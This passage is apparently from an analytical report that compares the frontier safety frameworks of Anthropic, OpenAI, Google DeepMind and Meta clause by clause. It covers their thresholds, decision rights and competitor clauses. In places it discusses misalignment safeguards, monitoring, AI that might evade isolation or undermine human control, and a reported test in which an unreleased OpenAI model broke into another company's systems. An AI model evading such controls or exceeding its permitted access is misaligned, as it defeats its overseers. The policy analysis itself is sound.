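| "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Binding rule | Models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | Specific measures may change if the new ones are at least as robust |
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Procedural duty | The calendar | Anyone | None |
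| Publish an analysis within "30 days of determining" that an internal model poses significantly more risk | Procedural duty | That determination | Anthropic | None |
| Keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report "or track and report noteworthy changes" | Procedural duty | A change in practice | Anthropic | Reporting the change |
| "we will complete a full external review process" | Procedural duty | A Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted" | Anthropic on capability; the RSO, chief executive, board or Trust on redaction | None |
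| "The CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" | Decision right | Each Risk Report | No judgement needed | None |
| "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" | Decision right joined to a procedural duty | Marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead | Not stated | None |
| "upon the LTBT's request, we will conduct a public or private external review" | Decision right joined to a procedural duty | The Trust's request | The Trust | None |
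| Reviewers "will not be restricted in what they can publish" | Decision right | An external review | No judgement needed | Confidential information |
| "we will promptly investigate" reports of noncompliance | Procedural duty | A report from a member of staff | The member of staff | None |
| Policy changes "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" | Decision right | A proposal from the chief executive and the RSO | The chief executive and the RSO | None |
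| "strive to avoid" weakening Roadmap goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them" | Statement of intent | A goal that Anthropic is going to miss | Anthropic | Any other reason for the change |
| "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (the industry-wide recommendations) | Statement of intent | A capability threshold | Anthropic | None needed |
| "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Prohibition with a competitor clause | A highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Anthropic | Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead |
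| "we would strongly consider pausing" | Statement of intent | None | Anthropic | None needed |

### The duty to maintain ASL-3

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a numbered set of safeguards. Anthropic applies ASL-3 to models that could help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. The main safeguard is a group of classifiers, separate AI systems that check prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from them. It also attacks its own safeguards to find weaknesses (red-teaming), pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protects the model's weights. Its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 required more than one person to authorise access to the weights. Since May 2025, the security half of the standard has not covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

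This is the policy's firmest clause about safety itself rather than paperwork. It requires the classifiers to be at least as robust as the first version Anthropic deployed. Replacing them with something weaker would breach the policy, and outsiders who test jailbreaks could gather evidence of the breach.

The difficulty is that the clause appears in a table column headed "our plan as a company". According to a footnote, the column is an overview of commitments that Anthropic makes elsewhere in the policy and in related documents, and does not indicate "any separate or additional plans". The closest rule elsewhere in the policy requires Anthropic to keep to the safeguards in its Risk Reports or report the changes. If that rule were the only source of the duty, Anthropic could weaken ASL-3 without breaching the policy, as long as it reported the change.

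The clause's wording, "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time", counts against that reading because it specifies a definite act and a definite minimum. The footnote also calls the column's contents "commitments". It therefore seems right to class the clause as binding, though a company that wanted to argue otherwise would have some grounds.

### Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic must state in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The report must cover every publicly released model and some that only staff can use, including any that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant risk, it must acknowledge this even when rivals' models add so much risk that its own contribution is small.

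The three-to-six-month interval is easy to check, but it means that Risk Reports do not come out with each new model, and the public models they cover are already on the market. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model is riskier. If that determination takes three months, Anthropic can take four months in total to publish the analysis without breaching the policy.

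Outside review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions. First, it must be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each make that finding alone, so none of them can block it. Second, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, a label that applies only if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A significantly redacted report on weaker models needs no reviewer unless the Trust asks for one.

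A reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there. The reviewer sees a version with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

The reviewer is free to publish anything except confidential information, so its freedom depends on how broadly the company defines "confidential". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose that this had happened. When these reviewers started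 work, Anthropic had not concluded that any of its models was highly capable, so the compulsory clause did not apply. If it did apply, a veto over publication would be hard to reconcile with it, and Jurkovic and her co-authors expect different terms in future.

### Who decides

The RSO has the longest list of powers. The RSO approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy, receives reports of breaches, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The last power affects every other clause, because most triggers contain words like "significantly" or "major" that need interpretation. The RSO is a member of staff, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints or may dismiss them. Caputo's complaint that members of OpenAI's advisory group had no protection against removal applies here too.

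The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment and development. The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them. No clause explicitly prohibits Anthropic from releasing a model without their approval, though the policy implies this by listing approval among the RSO's duties.

The board and the Trust normally see a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. Both must also approve the report only when the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the danger from other developers' models. This requirement is the closest thing in the policy to an outside veto, but the clause doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played "a major role", and the board and the Trust approve only the report, not the release. If the Trust refused, the public models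 in that report would already be in use, and the policy does not require Anthropic to withdraw them.

The Trust's greater power, electing and removing directors, lies outside the policy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, who hold a special class of shares that carries this power but no economic rights. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors the Trust elects was to rise in stages from one out of five to three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock-market listing, the Trust's directors make up a majority of the board. The trustees could therefore, in principle, replace directors who approved something reckless, but that is a slow way to stop a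 release.

The same filing gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports must not answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, a board member must also receive it. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report unredacted, so they could notice if the public version was misleading. About once a year, an outside firm is to check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but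 not whether its decisions were good.

The board can change any of this after consulting the Trust, but it does not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it does not have to give advance notice. The July 2026 update, for example, narrowed a duty. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to the unredacted Risk Reports, and the update replaced that rule with the figure of 200. The changelog cites the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons.

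### Two columns for one threshold

For each capability threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's plan in one column and what the whole industry should do in another. The columns differ most at the threshold for automated research and development, which is the point at which AI could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up their work.

| Danger | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
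|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who misuse or steal a model | Run "moonshot" research projects on security, and get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined | A strong argument that no user or team, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats | A strong argument that even malicious staff with full access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
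| The models themselves | Assess their behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings | A strong argument that they have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

The plan mostly lists activities, while the recommendations describe results, so Anthropic could complete every project in the middle column and still be unable to make any of the arguments in the right column. Meeting the recommendations would probably require security at the fourth of RAND's five levels and controls that bind even the chief executive. The recommendations also call for unusually careful evidence, because by then AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis and could have tampered with it.

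Anthropic states weaker expectations where the stakes are higher. For basic chemical and biological weapons, it expects to meet the industry standard continuously but does not guarantee this. For automated research, it only "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, which would not ensure safety if the rest of the industry were careless.

Most of the plan is also less binding than a rule, although its items follow the words "We will". The jailbreak item and the launch of the moonshot projects were both goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's published list of safety targets, until the company completed them and removed them in 2026. The policy describes Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". Since the plan column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, its "will" can be no more binding than the original commitments.

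The Roadmap's wording poses the same problem. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the jailbreak goal reads "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method", with a target date of 1 January 2027 and a report to measure success. Taken alone, that would be a binding rule, but Anthropic added that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, which suits a research goal better than a promise. The Roadmap's binding requirements are procedural. Anthropic must maintain it, publish it with redactions, and provide updates on whether it met the goals.

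### What counts as crossing the threshold

The automated research threshold also defines "highly capable", and so controls both compulsory outside review and the clauses about rivals. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A company also crosses it if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed, plausibly largely because of automation, and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

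Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would then mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. In July 2026 the company added that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without it.

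Reasonable people can disagree about whether this has happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

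On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy lets the company rely on what it expects as well as what it observes.

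That leaves it unclear whether any model counts as "highly capable". The policy applies the label to a model that crosses the threshold, but the threshold is a rate of progress, which is not a property of any one model. Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold and still has no highly capable model, so outside review is not yet required. A critic could answer that the threshold is meant to match the definition, and that the models driving the acceleration should qualify. Under the policy, the RSO settles such questions of interpretation.

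### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A contains the two clauses that can force a delay. The first applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their overall level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary.

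Anthropic's collective-action argument concerns a situation between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Neither clause requires a delay in that situation, because the first stops applying if there is a single close competitor and the second if there is a single reckless one.

The evidence requirements also make it easier for Anthropic to go ahead. To trigger the first clause, Anthropic needs "clear evidence" about what other companies will soon develop, which those companies have strong reasons to hide. To escape it, Anthropic need only "no longer believe" that it has a significant lead. Even if the discretionary words are read in Anthropic's favour, the clause forbids the company to continue without a strong safety argument once it has recorded that it is far ahead. But Anthropic could avoid recording that. It concedes that it will often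 lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

A third clause applies if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Some readers of the rewritten policy wondered whether Anthropic would pause only in the cases listed in Appendix A. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, and said this had always been true. Logically, this adds little, because nothing in the policy had forbidden a pause. The accompanying promise to "strongly consider" a pause is a statement of intent.

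Anthropic used that freedom in late November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause did not cover development, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". He presented the company's recent steps as voluntary. The policy sets no minimum length for a voluntary pause and no condition that Anthropic must meet before resuming releases.

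## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, clause by clause

OpenAI still has the kind of prohibition that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities until safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and requires it to halt development of the most dangerous models until it has worked out what safeguards they need. Both rules apply by default whatever rivals do, but a separate clause lets OpenAI lower its standards if a rival is careless. OpenAI also decides whether a model is dangerous enough for the rules to apply and what would satisfy them, which weakens both rules.

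Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, is still in force. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way by August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another AI company's systems during a test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said only that it would "evolve" the framework, and gave no date. No successor had appeared by early December, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released on 17 November, still uses version 2's categories and thresholds. OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, written to fit new laws, but said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

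### What counts as High or Critical

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has removed figures of this sort from its definition. OpenAI's framework covers three "Tracked Categories" of ability, each with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one at the Critical threshold opens a new route with no ready precedent.

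| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to novices with basic technical training in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
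| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

The thresholds now matter in practice. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two November models, Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

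The 2021 baseline for biology is sensible because its date is fixed. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the chatbots already on the market, each might add only a little and none would ever cross the threshold. Most of the other wording is looser, since somebody has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help or as "many" critical systems.

The self-improvement threshold is easier to measure. OpenAI gives the example of an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in four weeks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only that the pace of progress double, so a company could cross it well before reaching OpenAI's Critical level. However, the two companies measure from different baselines.

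Changing the categories can also change the rules. In Version 2, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category, along with every prohibition attached to it, on the grounds that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its usage policies and its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by the argument for the change, and pointed out that the old Critical threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act.

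### The clauses

Three bodies appear throughout the framework. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal committee with members from several departments. "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone they designate. The board of directors has a Safety and Security Committee.

| Clause | Kind | Trigger | Who judges the trigger | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High models "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before release | Prohibition | A model reaches High | The SAG, then leadership | Competitor clause |
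| "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified Critical standards | Prohibition | A model reaches Critical | The SAG, then leadership | None |
| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development" | Prohibition | A model reaches Critical | The SAG, then leadership | Competitor clause |
| "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" | Prohibition | Large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability | The SAG, then leadership | Competitor clause |
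| "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations" | Procedural duty | The planned release of a covered model | OpenAI, or the SAG in unclear cases | None |
| "We will release information about our Preparedness Framework results" | Procedural duty | A major deployment | OpenAI | Redaction |
| "track and appropriately investigate" possible breaches | Procedural duty | A report or other sign of a breach | OpenAI | None |
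| "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year | Procedural duty | The calendar | No judgement needed | None |
| The SAG makes "expert recommendations" | Decision right | Each covered release | No judgement needed | Leadership can decide without the SAG |
| Leadership makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks" | Decision right | Each covered release | No judgement needed | None |
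| The board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" | Decision right | "Where necessary" | The board | None |
| "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Decision right (the competitor clause) | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Does not apply: the clause is itself an exit |
| Outside testing "when available and feasible" | Statement of intent | A release that warrants deeper testing | OpenAI | None needed |
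| "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reaches Critical | Statement of intent | A model approaches Critical | OpenAI | None needed |

OpenAI's procedural duties are looser than Anthropic's. OpenAI sets no deadline for publishing its results, although it said when announcing version 2, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would continue to publish them "with each frontier model release". The annual review does not have to change anything or produce a public document, so an outsider cannot tell whether it took place.

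### When risk is "sufficiently minimized"

Under the High rule, OpenAI runs automated tests before a release, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a high score alone does not place the model at High. The SAG can also ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or tests by experts. If the model is at High, staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The SAG then assesses whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation to leadership.

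OpenAI does not define how small a risk must be to be acceptable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The best reply is that OpenAI must choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it has to be. But the company sets that level separately for each safeguard and does not promise to publish it.

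The December 2023 beta had a clearer test, which barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" risk after safeguards. OpenAI now describes its old practice of re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model as flawed. That seems right, since a model that refuses every dangerous question will do badly on such a test even if a simple jailbreak would restore the ability. The newer method is better, but it gives outsiders a vaguer rule.

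Even if every discretionary word is read in OpenAI's favour, the company may not release a model that it has recorded as High while believing that the safeguards are insufficient. Leadership's power to accept "any residual risks" more plausibly covers the risk that remains after sufficient safeguards than the risk of releasing without them. Otherwise the words "must have" would have no effect. The clause therefore counts as a prohibition, though OpenAI decides both whether a model is High and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

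### Safeguards before internal use

Most of the High rules apply to release, but one applies to use inside the company. Before it deploys a model with High cyber ability internally on a large scale, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, the possibility that the model pursues harmful actions nobody asked for. This is because a model good at hacking might get around the isolated environments and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

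OpenAI could meet this requirement by arguing that the model lacks the ability to act alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions rule out serious harm, that monitoring would catch such harm, or that the model has no access to anything it could damage. One of these arguments is enough if it covers every plausible route to harm.

The framework does not define "large-scale", and nobody outside the company can easily see how widely its staff use a model. Stein-Perlman also noticed that only the cyber category triggers these safeguards. For High self-improvement, the table requires only security controls, which is odd because a model that does the work of an engineer is most likely to cause trouble inside the company. A separate list of less developed risks includes a misalignment report for any High or Critical model that can carry out a severe attack without human direction, but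 only as a "potential response". The omission of self-improvement makes no difference for a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose cyber rating already brings it under the rule.

### The halt rule and its two judgements

In all three categories, OpenAI is to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This sounds like the strongest rule in either company's policy. Although it appears only in a table column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", it is definite enough to class as binding.

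OpenAI first has to judge whether a model has reached Critical. It tests every covered model before deployment, but tests a model during development only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage, and it chooses when to do so. The SAG may then decide whether a worrying result needs further investigation. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached Critical, a finding that the halt rule does not address. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but doesn't extend the halt to them.

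OpenAI then judges when the halt can end. It writes the Critical standard itself, and no outsider has to approve it. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or add it to the framework, and version 2 contains only examples of safeguards for High models.

The halt also ends once OpenAI has *specified* the standard, even if the safeguards don't exist yet. If the SAG finds on Monday that a model is Critical and leadership adopts a written standard on Tuesday, the halt ends on Tuesday. A different clause still requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, but it uses the same undefined phrase, and OpenAI again decides whether it has met the requirement. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged both that Astra met the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

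Development may need to resume before the safeguards are complete, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is itself further development. A halt that lasted until the safeguards worked could prevent OpenAI from building some of them. A narrower exemption for safety work would have solved this problem. As written, the rule forbids OpenAI to continue developing a model it has recorded as Critical while it has no standard at all. That could still be useful, because OpenAI would have to stop and write one.

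### What a careless rival changes

Section 4.3 deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
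- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

Anyone who knew that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards could notice a missing acknowledgement. Outsiders could partly check the comparison with the rival by trying to jailbreak both models. Only OpenAI assesses the overall risk, and that condition matters most because "more protective" is a low bar if the rival has almost no protection.

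The reasoning behind the clause works best for misuse. If terrorists can already get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, blocking them at OpenAI achieves less. The reasoning works badly for misalignment, because a rival's uncontrolled model does not make OpenAI's own any safer to run, and a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger. Section 4.3 does not distinguish between these cases, although its condition about overall risk would, if OpenAI applied it honestly, rule out most weakening of safeguards against misalignment. Several companies could also each make a change that seemed harmless alone and together raise the risk a good deal.

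OpenAI's default is nonetheless stronger than Anthropic's, because it still binds a company that knows little about its competitors. OpenAI needs good evidence about competitors before it may relax, whereas Anthropic's clauses oblige it to delay only if it has such evidence.

However, the SAG must also consider rivals in its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about how well other developers protect their models. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this step publicly. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards in a routine assessment because a dangerous model was already available, without invoking section 4.3.

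### Who may decide, and who may overrule

Appendix B gives the SAG broad duties but little power. The group reviews the evidence for each covered release, assesses the remaining risk and recommends what to do. The framework tells it to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and can also decide without the SAG's participation so that the group cannot "filibuster".

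The framework has a fast track for emergencies, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. Leadership can also act alone when there is no emergency. One person at OpenAI can make the final decision on a release, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together.

That person also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. Caputo criticised this kind of dependence in OpenAI's 2024 arrangements, and version 2 did not remove it. The SAG makes the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but leadership is responsible for "all final decisions", and OpenAI does not explain which prevails.

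The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand information, but only the full board can reverse a decision. Leadership does not have to consult either before a release, so the board may have to reverse a decision after the model is public.

Leadership also controls changes to the framework. The SAG reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same process as any other decision. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy, but OpenAI's chief executive can both apply a rule and rewrite it unless the board steps in. Employees provide a modest check because they can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and might learn that leadership had rejected the SAG's advice.

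### Outside testing and the expected update

OpenAI says it "will work with third-parties" to evaluate its models, but only if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". These qualifications would make it hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise, so the clause is a statement of intent despite the word "will". Outside tests of safeguards come with similar conditions. The SAG may also seek independent expert opinions, but this is a decision right that it does not have to use.

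In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written a Critical standard, but it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It did not meet that expectation. The expectation partly explains the halt rule, which was there in case OpenAI ran out of time. The expected update was not a binding deadline, though, and the framework contains no other provision for a model that reaches Critical before the update.

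### The November 2026 account

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from training to deployment. It describes current practice and does not replace version 2 of the framework. Critics could show that the description was false, but OpenAI could change a practice described there without breaking the framework, unless version 2 also requires that practice.

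Parts of the account nevertheless read like rules. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model cannot advance from one stage to the next until it and its safeguards have passed a safety review. In a framework, this would be a prohibition. Before staff use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Version 2 of the framework requires safeguards against misalignment at this point only for large-scale use of models with High cyber ability. OpenAI also describes outside testing of its most capable models without the framework's qualifier "when available and feasible".

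The formal decision rights look much the same. The SAG may check decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). One difference is that the SAG decides whether to make a safety incident public if people at OpenAI disagree, whereas it only advises on releasing a model.

OpenAI's August post already included some precise requirements. For example, if monitoring raises a top-priority alarm and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule sets a time limit and makes pausing the default, which the halt rule does not do for a model whose status is uncertain. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier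 reinforcement learning run, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Until it codifies them, OpenAI can change practices that go beyond version 2 without even the SAG review that amending the framework requires.

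## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft all revised their frameworks in the first half of 2026. Each now promises, in some form, not to release a dangerous model until the company has judged the remaining risk acceptable. They differ mainly in who makes that judgement and how much a rival's carelessness can affect it.

### Google DeepMind and its unnamed approver

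Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) are the main capability thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. In July it was still the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page.

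The company tests each new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, though it may skip this when sharing a model with only a few trusted testers. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the CCLs, to catch a model that might cross one before the next round of tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company makes a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. But if Google DeepMind judges that the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Moving it can be sensible, because a model can sometimes pass a test without having the dangerous capability the test is meant to detect. But it is also one way for a company to get used to danger gradually, as Chris Painter of METR feared.

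Under the main rule, a model that has reached one of these levels can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a CCL, that body must also have a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. The rule combines a prohibition with a decision right, since it forbids release without a recorded approval. But Google DeepMind does not identify the governance function, so outsiders cannot rule out that the approver is the head of the team that built the model. The framework's new governance section is a single paragraph that calls responsibilities "clearly defined" without defining them. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin, although it considers the update an improvement overall.

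For misuse, the rule covers only external release. For automated research and for models that might evade oversight, it also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as letting a model build the company's security infrastructure. The rule does not cover further development, for which the only condition is adequate security for the model's weights. No clause requires Google DeepMind to stop training a model if that security is inadequate. METR counted Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but it did so in December 2025, before version 3.1.

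#### Security that depends on everyone else

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each CCL, using RAND's five-level scale. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends "Level 2+", meaning Level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends Level 3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and Level 4 once AI can replace any of Google's capabilities research teams at roughly the same cost.

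Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking, but it recommends a security level aimed at less capable thieves. It reasons that automated defences could limit the damage from a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation.

These levels are recommendations to the whole field, and Google DeepMind can accept a lower level for its own models. It may "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for example because similar models have the same protection, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The security clause is therefore a decision right. The comparison with similar models is its weaker part, because two companies that both used it could each cite the other's security and never improve their own.

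At Level 4, Google DeepMind writes that the field "as a whole" must adopt the recommendation. In the introduction, it says more generally that safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. These statements give the company a reason to wait for the others, although they are not strictly an exit clause, because it does not say that it will wait. The reasoning is sound when several companies have equally dangerous models, because a thief can target the least secure company, but it fails when Google DeepMind is the first to build such a model, because its own security then largely determines whether anyone else gets it.

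When Google DeepMind assesses misuse risk for a release decision, it may also consider whether another public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. It does not require the rigorous confirmation or public acknowledgement that OpenAI's competitor clause does. But unlike OpenAI, it separates misuse from misalignment, and it does not list rivals' models as a factor for automated research or misalignment.

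A model reaches Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth if the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's halt rule does not cover this kind of uncertainty. However, reaching the level only requires Google DeepMind to assess the risk periodically and, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, to add safeguards.

### Meta: from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

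On 7 April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's February 2025 text. The new framework has three risk tiers: critical, high, and moderate or lower. According to the change log, the measure for critical models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta nevertheless called the new version "more rigorous" in its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

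That description has some merit. Meta's old main standard required a model to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in it. Now a model usually only has to "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor, so more models should fall into the upper tiers. Meta also added loss of control as a category and a duty to publish a preparedness report for each major release.

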